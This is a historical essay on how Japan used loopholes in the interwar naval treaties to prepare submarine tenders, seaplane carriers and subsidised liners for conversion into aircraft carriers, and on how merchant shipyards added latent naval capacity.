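Article XI, which capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, exempted ships used for fleet duties, troop transport or other support, provided they were not built specifically as fighting ships. Navies needed this exemption because some auxiliaries exceeded the cap, such as Britain's 15,000-ton submarine depot ship Medway. The article set no limits on an auxiliary's speed, guns or aircraft. The exemption depended entirely on the ship's purpose, which foreign governments had to judge for themselves.

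### Ryūjō

Japan first got around the definition by building a small carrier, Ryūjō. The navy planned the ship at about 8,000 tons, with one hangar and space for 24 aircraft, and the Mitsubishi yard at Yokohama laid the keel on 26 November 1929. To save weight, the designers left out armour except for some plating beside the engines and ammunition.

The London treaty removed the advantage five months later. Its new definition, in the text published by NavWeaps, covered carriers "whatever [their] displacement" and made no exception for ships under construction. Ryūjō now counted towards Japan's carrier allowance, which reduced the tonnage remaining after Akagi and Kaga from 27,200 to about 19,000, before any deduction for the older carrier Hōshō.

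While Ryūjō was still on the slipway, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted the ship to carry, so the designers added a second hangar above the first. The sides amidships rose 49 feet above the water instead of 15, on a narrow hull designed for much less weight. In March 1934 another top-heavy Japanese warship, the torpedo boat Tomozuru, capsized in a storm. The navy sent Ryūjō back to the yard for ballast and a stronger keel, and again after a typhoon flooded its hangar in September 1935. By 1936 it displaced about 10,400 tons, so it would have counted as a carrier even under the old definition.

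Ryūjō was the only carrier of its type that Japan completed, so the gap in the 1922 definition had little effect on the balance of carriers, though it did lead Japan to build a poor ship.

The 1930 treaty kept the word "exclusive" in its definition of an aircraft carrier, which left room for ships that carried aircraft but also served another purpose. It stated that a landing deck did not turn a cruiser into a carrier, but it allowed such decks on only 25 per cent of a power's cruiser tonnage. For the United States, this came to 80,875 tons, enough for eight of Moffett's flying-deck cruisers, which Congress never funded. The treaty also banned landing decks on existing battleships.

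### What the 1930 treaty exempted

The United States, Britain and Japan were now limiting their total tonnage of cruisers and destroyers, so they needed to say which small ships and auxiliaries did not count. Article 8 exempted three classes of naval surface ship.

| Feature | Smallest warships | Small, slow warships | Auxiliaries and transports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | Up to 600 tons | Over 600 and up to 2,000 tons | No limit |
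| Largest gun | No limit | 6.1 inches | 6.1 inches |
| Guns above 3 inches | No limit | Four | Four |
| Designed speed | No limit | 20 knots | 20 knots |
| Torpedoes | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Equipment for laying mines | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Armour plate | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Aircraft | No rule | No rule | No equipment for landing; one catapult on the centre line or one on each side; no more than three aircraft if the ship could launch them |

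For auxiliaries, the list replaced a judgement about purpose with features that an observer could check, at least in principle. But it limited the features that a shipyard could most easily change later. A yard can add guns, remove catapults and, with more effort, replace the engines, but it can do much less to change the length and shape of a hull. Because the treaty set no limit on an auxiliary's size, a navy could build a hull long enough for a flight deck, give it modest engines and keep it outside every tonnage limit.

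The wording on aircraft left another gap. The ban on torpedoes covered ships "designed or fitted" to launch them, but the ban on landing aircraft covered only ships "fitted" to receive them. A ship designed for a flight deck but built without one therefore met the condition.

The reporting rules also did not cover exempt ships. A government had to send the other powers the dimensions, displacement and largest gun calibre of each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine, but it did not have to tell them anything about a new submarine tender.

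The treaty was stricter about seaplane carriers, which launch floatplanes by catapult and lift them from the water with cranes. It named three existing ships (France's Commandant Teste, Italy's Miraglia and Australia's Albatross) and left their tonnage out of the totals. A new seaplane carrier had to meet the limits for exempt ships or count as the type of warship it most resembled.

### Five auxiliaries that became carriers

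Japan laid down three submarine tenders and two seaplane carriers between 1933 and 1936 with later conversion in mind. A submarine tender supplies submarines with fuel, torpedoes and repairs, so, like a carrier, it needs a large hull with plenty of storage and workshop space. Haze Gray's *Auxiliary Seaplane Carriers*, a reference page on warships, describes the seaplane carriers Chitose and Chiyoda as part of a "Shadow Program". Their designers meant them to be easy to convert into oilers, submarine tenders or light carriers, so the navy could wait to choose until it knew which it needed.

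| Ship | Built as | Laid down | Completed in original role | Conversion | Time taken | Carrier's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taigei | Submarine tender | 12 April 1933 | 31 March 1934 | 20 December 1941 to 30 November 1942 | 11 months (planned: 3) | Ryūhō |
| Tsurugisaki | Submarine tender | 3 December 1934 | 15 January 1939 | Early 1941 to early 1942 | About a year | Shōhō |
| Takasaki | Submarine tender | 20 June 1935 | Never | During fitting-out, to 27 December 1940 | Up to 4½ years from launch | Zuihō |
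| Chitose | Seaplane carrier | 26 November 1934 | 25 July 1938 | 26 January 1943 to 1 January 1944 | 11 months | Chitose |
| Chiyoda | Seaplane carrier | 14 December 1936 | 15 December 1938 | August 1942 to 31 October 1943 | About 14 months | Chiyoda |

Taigei needed the most work. The yard replaced its unreliable diesel engines with destroyer turbines of 52,000 horsepower and added a 607-foot flight deck, with two lifts to the hangar. It also had to strengthen the hull, which the navy had built with a new welding technique that its workers had not yet mastered. MacDonald (1963) notes in *The End of the 'Bokubokan' in WW II*, a history in a US Navy magazine, that American bombs delayed the ship further on 18 April 1942, during the Doolittle Raid, the first American air attack on Japan. But a three-month conversion should have ended around 20 March, so the work was already four weeks late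 by then.

The date of Tsurugisaki's completion as the carrier Shōhō is less certain. MacDonald puts it nearly two years after Zuihō's, which would be late 1942. But American aircraft sank Shōhō on 7 May 1942, so early 1942 must be closer.

Chitose and Chiyoda needed much less alteration. They kept their engines, and according to Navypedia, conversion raised their standard displacement only from 11,023 tons to 11,190 and left their speed almost unchanged at about 29 knots. Builders widened the hulls by about six and a half feet and added a flight deck and lifts. History of War's *Chitose Class aircraft carrier* says the work went quickly because the ships already had some of the facilities a carrier needs. Even so, one conversion took 11 months and the other about 14.

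This was slower than arming a liner but faster than building a carrier. Ryūjō, a ship of similar size, took almost three and a half years from keel laying to commissioning. The much larger Taihō, built during the war, took 32 months. By designing ships for conversion, Japan saved perhaps two years on each small carrier, though it had simply done most of the hull work earlier.

Together the five carriers displaced roughly 60,000 tons, about three-quarters of the carrier tonnage the treaties had allowed Japan. They could carry about 150 aircraft, slightly more than two large carriers of the Shōkaku class. They were much less impressive as a reserve for a sudden war. Only Zuihō was in service as a carrier when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Shōhō entered service early in 1942 and sank in its first battle. When Japan lost four large carriers at Midway in June 1942, Taigei was still in the yard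 and work on the two seaplane carriers had not begun. The navy planned to convert two later seaplane carriers, Mizuho and Nisshin, but American forces sank them first.

### What was lawful

Neither treaty stopped Japan from designing a naval auxiliary for later conversion. The 1922 ban on peacetime preparations applied to merchant ships, and the negotiators wrote no equivalent for a navy's own tenders. Japan also had no duty to announce its plans for these ships, so it acted lawfully when it concealed their purpose.

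Their speed is more doubtful. Taigei was the only one of the five that Japan completed while the limits were in force. A recognition sheet in the Division of Naval Intelligence's *ONI 41-42* (1943), an American guide to the Japanese navy, lists it with a speed of 20 knots, four 5-inch guns, two catapults and three aircraft. If the catapults were on opposite sides of the ship, the speed and the numbers of guns, catapults and aircraft were all the highest that the treaty allowed an exempt auxiliary. This match suggests that the Americans took the figures from Japanese publications, or that the designers worked directly from the treaty.

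However, the exemption depended on a ship's designed speed, and Taigei's diesels produced only about half the power its designers expected. If the ship reached 20 knots on half power, they must have designed it to go faster, and it should have counted towards Japan's cruiser tonnage. This inference is uncertain because the American figure for its speed may not have come from a measurement.

When Japan completed Chitose in July 1938, the ship exceeded the exempt limits. It could reach 29 knots and carried 24 seaplanes and four catapults. At 11,023 tons it was also too heavy to be a cruiser. But no treaty limited Japan's navy by then, so whether Japan broke the rules depends on the plans when the yard laid the keel in November 1934, not on the finished ship's specifications. If those plans already called for turbines and 24 aircraft, Japan was building a ship that the treaty did not exempt.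 If the navy added these features after 1936, it broke no rule.

The same doubt applies to Tsurugisaki and Takasaki. Both were afloat before the limits expired, with diesel engines intended to drive them at 29 knots, but neither entered service until 1939 or later. The issue hardly matters for Chiyoda, because the yard laid its keel only 17 days before the limits ended.

All five ships became carriers years after the limits had lapsed, when Japan could also build new carriers openly. The auxiliaries gave Japan extra hulls that it had started, and in Taigei's case finished, while the limits still barred it from having more carriers.

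### What American intelligence knew

American officers knew that these auxiliaries existed, but often did not know what had become of them. One of their intelligence sheets, dated June 1943, still lists Taigei as a submarine tender, seven months after the ship had become the carrier Ryūhō.

The dimensions on the sheet are a clue to the ship's other purpose. The waterline length is 647 feet 4 inches and the beam is 59 feet 2 inches, so the hull was almost 11 times as long as it was wide. The ratio for the fast Mogami-class cruisers was about 10.5. A long, slender hull reduces resistance at high speed, which is of little use to a tender limited to 20 knots but suits a ship that will later receive a flight deck and bigger engines. The shape was good reason to suspect such a plan, though not proof of one, since a navy might have wanted a faster tender for other reasons.

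By August 1943 the Division of Naval Intelligence had identified Zuihō as the former Takasaki, converted in 1940, and had a report that Shōhō was sunk. It put question marks beside its estimates of Zuihō's size and speed, which were 15,000 tons and 25 knots. Zuihō actually displaced about 11,300 tons and could make 28 knots. Another of the division's sheets mentioned reports that Japan had converted tenders, oilers and passenger ships, but it still showed the Chitose class as seaplane carriers, although both ships were by then in the yards being converted to aircraft carriers.

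Japan never announced the conversions of Taigei, Chitose and Chiyoda. The US Pacific Fleet study *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding*, available on ibiblio, reported only that all three were believed to have become light carriers. The War Department's *Identification of Japanese Naval Vessels*, a manual for American soldiers, had separate chapters for carriers, seaplane tenders and submarine tenders. These categories made sense for recognising ships at sea, but a ship's current appearance gave little warning of what it might be converted into.

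These documents come from the war, when American attachés could no longer report from Tokyo, so they cannot show how well foreign officers would have monitored the same work in peacetime. A 600-foot flight deck is hard to hide from anyone who can see the yard, so an attaché would probably have noticed a conversion before it was finished. In 1934, he would have had more trouble establishing that a working submarine tender was also intended as a future carrier.

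### The definition of 1936

The second London treaty closed several of these gaps. The text published by NavWeaps defines a carrier as any surface warship "designed or adapted primarily" to carry and operate aircraft at sea. A ship no longer needed a flight deck to qualify, so one like Chitose would have counted as a carrier even while it flew only seaplanes. The treaty also replaced "exclusive" with "primarily", which made it harder to avoid the definition by giving a ship a second role.

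At the same time, the treaty relaxed the limits for auxiliaries, raising their maximum speed from 20 knots to 28 and allowing eight guns above 3 inches instead of four. The negotiators could accept this because they had given up limits on total tonnage, so a navy could have as many carriers as it liked and had less reason to disguise one as a tender.

Each signatory instead had to give the others four months' notice of conversions and send them a list of its auxiliaries, with their dimensions, horsepower, speed and intended service, updated every January. For a ship like Taigei, the list would have provided much of the information American intelligence still lacked in 1943. The notice requirement would also have revealed a planned three-month conversion before the work began. But Japan had not signed, so it did not have to provide the list or the notice.

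Even the new definition would not have covered every shadow carrier. A navy could still have designed a ship primarily as a submarine tender and secondarily as a carrier, and it would have counted as a tender under the treaty until it was converted. To ban such ships, the powers would have had to limit all large, fast auxiliaries, including many that no navy meant to convert.

### Ambiguity without a civilian use

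Taigei and Chitose were naval ships with naval crews, and any observer could tell them from merchant ships, so none of this ambiguity came from civilian use. It arose because the treaty limited some naval ships and exempted others. Vaynman and Volpe measure how easily the military and civilian forms of a technology can be told apart, but a technology can score highly on their measure and still be hard to sort into a treaty's categories.

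The difficulty arises wherever a rule applies only above a threshold, such as a limit on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. How serious it is depends on how much capability a ship, or anything else, gives up to stay below the threshold, and how easily that capability can be added later. Ryūjō was a weak carrier partly because its designers had to keep it small, and its later problems show how hard it was to add what they had left out. Taigei and Chitose, by contrast, had large hulls from the beginning. The treaty had kept them from being carriers mainly by restricting their equipment, which a shipyard could add in about a year.

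## Japan's subsidised liners and their conversion into carriers

The first aircraft carrier with a clear flight deck from bow to stern began as a passenger liner. In 1914 the Beardmore yard on the River Clyde was building Conte Rosso for an Italian shipping company, but stopped work when war broke out. The Admiralty bought the unfinished hull in 1916 and commissioned it in September 1918 as Argus, a carrier of about 14,500 tons with a speed of 20 knots. Argus was in British service when the Washington Conference met three years later, so the negotiators knew that a liner's hull could become a carrier. They nevertheless wrote Article XIV, the rule on merchant ships, with guns in mind.

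Japan later turned seven liners into naval carriers. The Japanese navy had helped to pay for most of them and influenced their design, whereas the Admiralty took over Conte Rosso when it was already under construction. The Japanese liners are the strongest case of a large warship with a civilian counterpart.

### What the subsidies paid for

Japan began subsidising new merchant ships on a large scale with the Ship Improvement Act of 1932. It paid owners up to ¥54 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), and the programme produced about 200,000 gross tons of very fast cargo ships. According to *The Strategical Value of Japan's New Merchant Fleet*, a late 1934 report by McClintock, the American vice consul at Kobe, the navy quietly added ¥5 a ton of its own. In return, owners had to meet the navy's "special provisions" for speed, range, tanks for liquid cargo, and gun mountings.

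At least one company probably refused the extra money. McClintock's informant, a Kobe shipowner, thought that Mitsui Bussan Kaisha had turned it down because it did not cover the cost of the navy's requirements. The chief surveyor in the region for Lloyd's, which set standards for merchant ships, disagreed on the grounds that about ¥35,000 a ship was more than enough for gun placements. McClintock concluded that the company did not want to owe the navy anything. But its six new freighters, built to suit its own trade, could steam at 18½ knots and met every naval requirement except the one for guns.

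The subsidies soon shrank. The finance ministry rejected a plan for another 500,000 gross tons, and the budget for 1935–36 offered only ¥30 a ton for 50,000 tons of ships. Meanwhile the cost of a fast diesel cargo ship had risen from ¥250 a ton to about ¥350. McClintock expected Nippon Yusen Kaisha (NYK), Japan's largest shipping line, to build new liners anyway, because it needed them and already depended on government contracts.

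Support became more generous again as the naval limits were ending. In July 1936, Dominion's *Japanese Shipping* (1936), a New Zealand newspaper report, described a plan that included 20-knot freighters "for defence and commercial purposes". By May 1937, according to Dominion's *Government Subsidy* (1937), the government was granting almost £2 million over four years for passenger liners, mostly to NYK and its main rival, Osaka Shosen Kaisha (OSK). The navy then agreed to pay 60 per cent of the cost of two exceptionally large liners for NYK.

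| Scheme | Payment | Share of building cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Ship Improvement Act, 1932 | Up to ¥54 a gross ton, plus ¥5 from the navy | up to 24% |
| Budget for 1935–36 | ¥26 a gross ton, plus ¥4 for "special provisions" | 9% |
| Two NYK liners ordered in 1938 | 60 per cent of the cost, from the navy | 60% |

The first two percentages use McClintock's prices for cargo ships, so they are only a rough guide to what a liner's owner received, but the difference is still large. Under the earlier schemes, the navy paid a small premium for useful features in ships that companies wanted anyway, whereas by 1938 it was paying most of the ship's cost.

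The gun mountings of the early 1930s may have broken Article XIV, which still bound Japan. McClintock went aboard some of NYK's new freighters and saw two gun placements on each. His description leaves it unclear whether these were only strengthened areas of deck, which were legal, or included fittings to hold a gun, which were not. He was not alarmed, since ships built under the American subsidy law of 1928 also had gun placements. He found it hard to inspect such ships closely in Japan, but pointed out that a dock foreman in any American port could check them.

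### The claim about the Asama Maru class

Asama Maru, Tatsuta Maru and Chichibu Maru were NYK liners of 17,000 gross tons that began trans-Pacific service in 1929 and 1930. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, calls them the first group of subsidised shadow carriers. If that is right, Japan was preparing to exceed its carrier limit more than six years before the limit expired.

The website gives no evidence for the claim. McClintock named all three ships among those with strengthened decks and gun placements, which a liner needed to become an armed merchant cruiser. He did not mention any provision for hangars, lifts or aircraft fuel. He might not have known about them, but he was writing specifically about the military value of Japanese merchant ships and had good sources in the industry.

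Japan also had little reason to disguise carriers as liners when it built these ships. It had not used up its carrier allowance, and until 1930 small carriers did not count towards it. During the war the navy used all three liners as transports and converted none of them. Before Asama Maru was lost in November 1944, the navy had converted a German liner that Japan had not designed for conversion.

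Historians sometimes say that the navy subsidised ten liners for conversion into carriers. Only seven candidates are better documented: three of the Nitta Maru class, two of the Argentina Maru class and the two large NYK liners of 1938. The total of ten therefore seems to include the three ships of the Asama Maru class, but it adds no evidence that they were meant for conversion. The navy probably planned to use them as armed cruisers or transports. Nothing in McClintock's report or in their later careers suggests that the navy had designed them to become carriers.

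### Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru

The two large liners that NYK ordered in late 1938, Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru, are a much clearer case. *Ships for Japan*, a newspaper report from June 1938, attributed Japan's wider liner programme to shipowners' hopes of carrying visitors to the 1940 Olympic Games in Tokyo. But Japan gave up the Games in July 1938, before NYK placed the order. Olympic traffic may have inspired the early plans, but the navy's money better explains why NYK went ahead.

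The navy's requirements went far beyond a stiffened deck. The design included:

- a double hull, and a lengthwise bulkhead to separate the two turbine rooms
- a stronger main deck and more height between decks, so that hangars would fit
- cabins and upper works arranged so that builders could later install aircraft lifts
- tanks for aviation fuel, and room for much more wiring than a liner needs

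NYK, the owner, wanted a speed of 24 knots to save fuel, while the navy wanted at least 25.5. They compromised by fitting engines powerful enough for the navy and limiting them to 80 per cent of full power in peacetime.

Weapons and Warfare describes it as strange that the designers provided no foundations for guns and no way to route the boiler smoke to one side, clear of a flight deck. Article XIV fitted this kind of conversion poorly, because it had regulated foundations for guns, and these liners could become carriers without having them in advance. If the article had still been in force, Japan could have argued that hangar space and fuel tanks were not preparations for "warlike armaments". Other governments could have replied that aircraft were armaments, but the text did not settle the point.

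Mitsubishi laid down Kashiwara Maru at Nagasaki on 20 March 1939, and Kawasaki laid down Izumo Maru at Kobe on 30 November. The navy bought both on 10 February 1941, while they were still on the slipways, and called them Ship No. 1001 and Ship No. 1002 to keep the conversions secret. It commissioned the first as Jun'yō on 3 May 1942 and the second as Hiyō on 31 July, about 15 and 18 months after buying them. By October 1941, the navy had owned both ships for eight months and had launched them. Weapons and Warfare praises the speed of the work but dates the takeover to that month.

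The navy paid ¥48.3 million for the two unfinished liners, budgeted another ¥38.1 million to convert them and spent ¥27.8 million on their guns and aircraft. The conversion budget was thus almost four-fifths of the purchase price, even though the designers had prepared for conversion. Conversion also saved little time overall. Jun'yō took 37 months from keel laying to commissioning and Hiyō took 32, compared with 36 for Hiryū, which the navy had ordered as a carrier.

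The subsidy gave the navy a choice. Until early 1941 it could have let NYK finish the ships and run them across the Pacific, with the company paying 40 per cent of the building cost and all the crews' wages. Like Argus, both ships were designed and begun as civilian vessels but never carried a paying passenger.

### Jun'yō beside purpose-built carriers

Jun'yō was nearly as heavy as Shōkaku, Japan's best carrier design of the period, and much heavier than Hiryū. The sizes, speeds and aircraft numbers below come mainly from *Design and capability of aircraft carriers during World War II*, a reference page that compares several navies' carriers.

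| Feature | Jun'yō | Hiryū | Shōkaku |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commissioned | May 1942 | July 1939 | August 1941 |
| Standard displacement (tons) | about 24,000 | 17,300 | 25,000–26,700 |
| Length (feet) | 718 | 746 | 845 |
| Engine power (horsepower) | 56,250 | 153,000 | 160,000 |
| Speed (knots) | 25.5 | 34 | 34 |
| Aircraft ready for use | 48 | 57 | 72 |
| Aircraft in reserve | 5 | 16 | 12 |

The largest penalty was in speed. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 25.5 knots to 34 takes

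(34 ÷ 25.5)³ ≈ 2.4 times as much power

For Jun'yō that would have meant about 133,000 horsepower. Merchant engines could not produce that much power in the space available, because their builders valued economy and long life over lightness. Jun'yō's machinery weighed at least four times as much as Hiryū's per horsepower.

A slow carrier had trouble keeping up with the fleet and launching its aircraft. Carriers steam into the wind to help aircraft take off, and each knot of speed shortens the run they need. Jun'yō was 8.5 knots slower than Shōkaku and had no catapult to make up the difference.

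Protection was the other main weakness. The sides of Jun'yō's engine rooms had two one-inch plates of strong steel, and its magazines and aviation fuel tanks had a single layer. Shōkaku had up to 6.5 inches of armour beside its magazines. Taihō, a purpose-built carrier that joined the fleet in 1944, had an armoured flight deck, as MacDonald notes. Jun'yō's aircrews lived in the liner's original wood-panelled cabins, which were a serious fire risk. The navy replaced the cabins with steel compartments only in the summer of 1944, when it also packed concrete around the fuel tanks.

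Japan had already lost Hiyō in June 1944, at the Battle of the Philippine Sea, when an American aircraft torpedoed the ship and petrol vapour exploded. Japanese carriers in general had poor defences against fuel vapour, so the loss does not by itself show that the civilian design was at fault. Taihō, a purpose-built carrier, blew up in the same battle for the same reason after a single torpedo hit.

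Despite these faults, Jun'yō fought as a front-line carrier. Its aircraft attacked Dutch Harbor in Alaska in June 1942. The navy had at first rated it as an auxiliary carrier, but reclassified it as a regular one in July, after the losses at Midway. In October, at the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands, its aircraft helped to finish off the American carrier Hornet. Hiyō missed that battle because a fire had cut its speed to 16 knots. Haze Gray places the pair between heavy and light fleet carriers, which seems fair. They were worth having in 1942 partly because Japan had few other carriers left.

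By August 1943 American intelligence knew that the carriers were converted liners, but it overestimated their speed. A recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence correctly identifies Hiyō as the former Izumo Maru but lists the class's speed as 28 knots.

### The slower conversions

The other five liners made much weaker carriers. Three were sister ships that NYK built for its passenger service to Europe, one was an OSK liner for South America, and one was the German liner Scharnhorst, which had the same name as the battleship. Scharnhorst was in Kobe when war began in Europe and could not get home, so the Japanese navy took it over in 1942.

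| Carrier | Original liner | Launched | Conversion finished | Time taken | Speed (knots) | Aircraft, with spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Taiyō | Kasuga Maru | September 1940 | September 1941 | 4 months | 21 | 27 |
| Un'yō | Yawata Maru | October 1939 | May 1942 | 6 months | 21 | 30 |
| Chūyō | Nitta Maru | May 1939 | November 1942 | 6 months | 21 | 30 |
| Kaiyō | Argentina Maru | December 1938 | November 1943 | 11 months | 23 | 24 |
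| Shin'yō | Scharnhorst | December 1934 | December 1943 | About a year | 22 | 33 |

The first three conversions were quick because the yards did little work on the ships. For Taiyō, workers cleared the hull down to the upper deck, put a 300-foot hangar on top, and added a flight deck, two lifts and anti-aircraft guns. They kept the original engines and fitted no arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. Kaiyō took longer because its yard replaced the diesel engines with turbines, yet the ship gained only about two knots. Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō* adds that Japanese designers usually wasted part of the hull by making the hangar too short and supporting the ends of the flight deck on girders.

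Peacetime preparation probably also saved some time. History of War's *Taiyo Class aircraft carriers* states that the NYK sisters' design made conversion easy, and each took about half as long to convert as Scharnhorst, which had not been prepared. The comparison is loose, since Japanese yards were much busier in 1943 than in 1941. Scharnhorst's conversion still shows that a navy could turn a large liner into a carrier without having planned to, so a ban on peacetime preparations would have delayed such conversions by months at most.

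None of the five joined the main carrier force. They were too slow to operate with it, and Japan had no catapults like those that helped even slower American escort carriers launch heavily loaded aircraft. The navy used them mostly to deliver aircraft to distant bases and to train pilots. A few days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Taiyō was ferrying fighters to the Pacific island of Palau. Some later escorted convoys, but American submarines sank four of the five between December 1943 and November 1944.

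Here, too, American officers knew the ships' origins but overestimated their capacity. The Division of Naval Intelligence credited the Taiyō class with 48 aircraft, at least 18 more than any of the three ships could carry.

A navy could turn a working passenger liner into a carrier, as Japan did with Nitta Maru, Yawata Maru, Argentina Maru and Scharnhorst, but all four became second-line ships. The navy had largely paid for the two liners that became front-line carriers, helped to design them, and bought them before launch. Civilian owners had no commercial reason to build a liner good enough for the battle fleet, since even 25.5 knots was faster than NYK wanted.

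### Seven of twenty-five

Japan's navy operated 25 aircraft carriers in all between December 1941 and the end of the war. Seven had begun as liners, five as submarine tenders or seaplane carriers, and three as battleships or battlecruisers. The other ten were carriers from the start. Together, the seven former liners displaced about 130,000 tons, well above the 81,000 that the treaties had allowed Japan for all its carriers. They could carry about 250 aircraft, but only about 60 per cent as many per ton as Shōkaku.

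Other ways of counting give different totals. A wartime list published by the Navy Department Library includes 16 carriers that Japan announced from 1941 to 1944, and seven of these are the same converted liners. However, the list includes some carriers that Japan never finished and omits three converted auxiliaries. The Japanese army also had flight decks fitted to two smaller passenger-cargo ships, Akitsu Maru and Nigitsu Maru, to transport its aircraft. The figure of 25 excludes these two ships and a few tankers that received flight decks near the end of the war.

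The liners were a disappointing means of sudden breakout. Only Taiyō was ready when Japan went to war, and it served as a transport. Jun'yō and Un'yō followed in May 1942, and the other four after Midway. A rival that noticed the conversions when they began in early 1941 would have had more than a year to respond before the first useful fighting carrier appeared.

### Which liners the treaty covered

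Work on every Japanese liner that became a naval carrier began after 31 December 1936, when Article XIV lapsed with the rest of the 1922 treaty. OSK's Argentina Maru was the first, laid down in February 1938. Work on NYK's three sister ships began in May 1938, December 1938 and January 1940, according to the reference page *Nitta Maru-class cargo liner*. Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru date from 1939. Scharnhorst was older, but it came from Germany, which had not signed the treaty.

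Weapons and Warfare is wrong to describe Jun'yō and Hiyō as part of a programme to get around treaty limits on tonnage. When Mitsubishi laid the first of the two keels, Japan had been free for more than two years to build as many carriers as it could afford, and it was already openly building the carriers Shōkaku and Zuikaku. Saving money is a more likely motive. The battleships Yamato and Musashi were taking up much of the navy's budget and steel, and a liner that NYK partly paid for was a cheap addition to the reserve.

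The planning is harder to date. Weapons and Warfare dates its start to soon after Japan left the system of naval limitation. That could mean January 1936, when Japan walked out of the London conference, or the end of that year, when its obligations ceased. The government funded the Nitta Maru class in 1937, so some design work may well have started while the treaty was in force. Drawing up designs would not have breached the treaty, because Article XIV covered only preparations made in ships.

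The Nitta Maru class also had a real commercial purpose that predated any known plan for conversion. In 1934 McClintock reported that NYK had long wanted to replace the old ships on its European route and intended to build three new liners. He expected them to have gun placements and a speed of at least 18 knots, like the company's other recent ships. Four years later NYK began building three liners for the same route, and by then the navy wanted carriers. The civilian need for the ships had not changed, so a foreign government that watched only NYK's orders and timetables would have had no reason to notice that their military purpose had shifted from mounting guns to carrying aircraft.

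## Latent capacity: merchant shipyards as a route to a larger navy

Japan could convert only as many liners as its shipping companies had afloat or on order. A government that wanted more ships had to build them, and it could use its merchant shipyards to do so. Their slipways, cranes and workers were part of its latent capacity for military production. Rivals in a treaty worry that such capacity eases breakout, a rapid move from treaty-compliant strength to strength above the limits.

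A navy can get a ship quickly by converting a finished one, because the hull and engines already exist. But each conversion takes a ship away from trade, and suitable hulls run out. During the Second World War, for example, the US Navy was converting C3s, a standard type of cargo ship, into small carriers. When C3 hulls ran short, it converted four oilers instead, according to The National Interest's *Casablanca*. A shipyard that switches to war work takes longer to deliver its first ship, but it then keeps delivering more.

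### What a merchant yard could supply

Many yards that built liners also built warships. John Brown's yard on the Clyde built Lusitania and the battlecruiser Hood, and Mitsubishi's yard at Nagasaki was already building the battleship Musashi when it laid down the liner that became the carrier Jun'yō. Such yards could build almost any warship if other firms supplied the guns and armour, but a yard that had built only freighters could do much less.

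A freighter yard could supply steelwork and labour for a battleship, but not the heavy turrets or thick armour, which came from a few specialised works. Britain reused old turrets in Vanguard, which suggests that turrets were hard to replace.

A cruiser had lighter guns and armour, so its engines were the bigger obstacle. Fast warships of the 1930s, such as the carrier Hiryū, needed about 150,000 horsepower. The small carriers that an American yard later built on merchant lines had 9,000, or 6 per cent as much. A cruiser's hull was also light for its length and highly stressed. Even experienced naval builders could make mistakes with such hulls, as the cracked welds of the Mogami class show.

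A merchant yard could supply nearly all of a small, slow carrier. The hull and engines could follow merchant practice, and the yard could build the hangar and flight deck from ordinary steel. Outside firms had to provide the catapult, radar and a few light guns.

Thomas Heinrich, a historian of American shipbuilding, points out in *Fighting Ships that Require Knowledge and Experience* (2014) that many wartime combat ships came from builders who had developed their skills over years. In *Anglo-American Naval Shipbuilding and Industrial Mobilization, 1937-1945*, he argues that the mass production of cargo ships is the wrong model for battleships, fleet carriers and destroyers, which experienced naval builders in Britain and the United States made in small batches. The capacity to build the strongest warships therefore lay mostly in yards that foreign attachés already knew to watch.

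### The Merchant Marine Act of 1936

In the *Merchant Marine Act, 1936*, passed six months before the Washington limits lapsed, Congress declared that the United States needed merchant ships that could serve as naval and military auxiliaries in wartime. Congress also created the US Maritime Commission to plan a fleet "readily and quickly convertible into transport and supply vessels".

A shipowner who wanted a subsidy applied to the commission, which sent the plans to the navy. The navy could suggest changes to make the ship suitable for "economical and speedy conversion into a naval or military auxiliary". The commission could seek bids from shipbuilders only after the navy had approved the plans.

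The subsidy covered the extra cost of building in an American yard instead of a foreign one. It was normally limited to a third of the American cost, or half in exceptional cases. The government paid for "national-defense features" separately and in full. If a ship cost $3.3 million, including $300,000 of defence features, the government would pay the $300,000 and up to $1 million of the rest. Ships in domestic trade got no ordinary subsidy, but the government still paid for their defence features. In 1938 Congress barred the commission from acquiring certain existing ships unless the navy certified that they would be useful in war.

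None of this clearly conflicted with Article XIV, the Washington treaty's rule on merchant ships, because the Act referred to transports, supply ships and auxiliaries and did not mention guns. But "auxiliary" could be interpreted broadly. In 1941, when the navy commissioned its first carrier converted from a cargo ship, it classed the ship as an auxiliary.

### Mormacmail becomes Long Island

That carrier was Long Island, which Sun Shipbuilding of Chester, Pennsylvania, had laid down in July 1939 as the cargo ship Mormacmail under a Maritime Commission contract. According to the Naval History Division's *Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships*, the navy acquired it on 6 March 1941 and commissioned it 88 days later, on 2 June.

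The conversion was quick partly because it was crude. According to Navypedia, the flight deck was 360 feet long and the hangar only 98, with one lift and one catapult. The navy lengthened the deck after trials that year, according to the Naval Historical Center's *USS Long Island (AVG-1, later ACV-1 and CVE-1), 1941-1947*. The work also depended on an experienced warship builder. Pacific Wrecks, a website on the Second World War, places the conversion at Newport News, which had built Ranger, Yorktown and Enterprise.

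Long Island had a top speed of only 16.5 knots and carried about 21 aircraft. The navy used it to test whether aircraft could operate from converted cargo ships, and then mainly to train pilots and deliver aircraft. Its low speed would have been a disadvantage in battle but was enough for deliveries. In August 1942 it launched two Marine Corps squadrons from 200 miles off Guadalcanal, the first to reach the island's captured airfield.

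The navy sold the ship for scrap in 1947, but a shipping line bought it and had it converted back to merchant service. It carried emigrants to Canada, then became a floating school and finally a student dormitory in Rotterdam.

### Fifty carriers from one yard

Henry Kaiser, an industrialist who had made his name in construction, proposed to mass-produce small aircraft carriers with the methods he was using for cargo ships. The navy refused at first. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the idea on 8 June 1942, and under pressure from the White House the navy accepted 50 ships, which became the Casablanca class.

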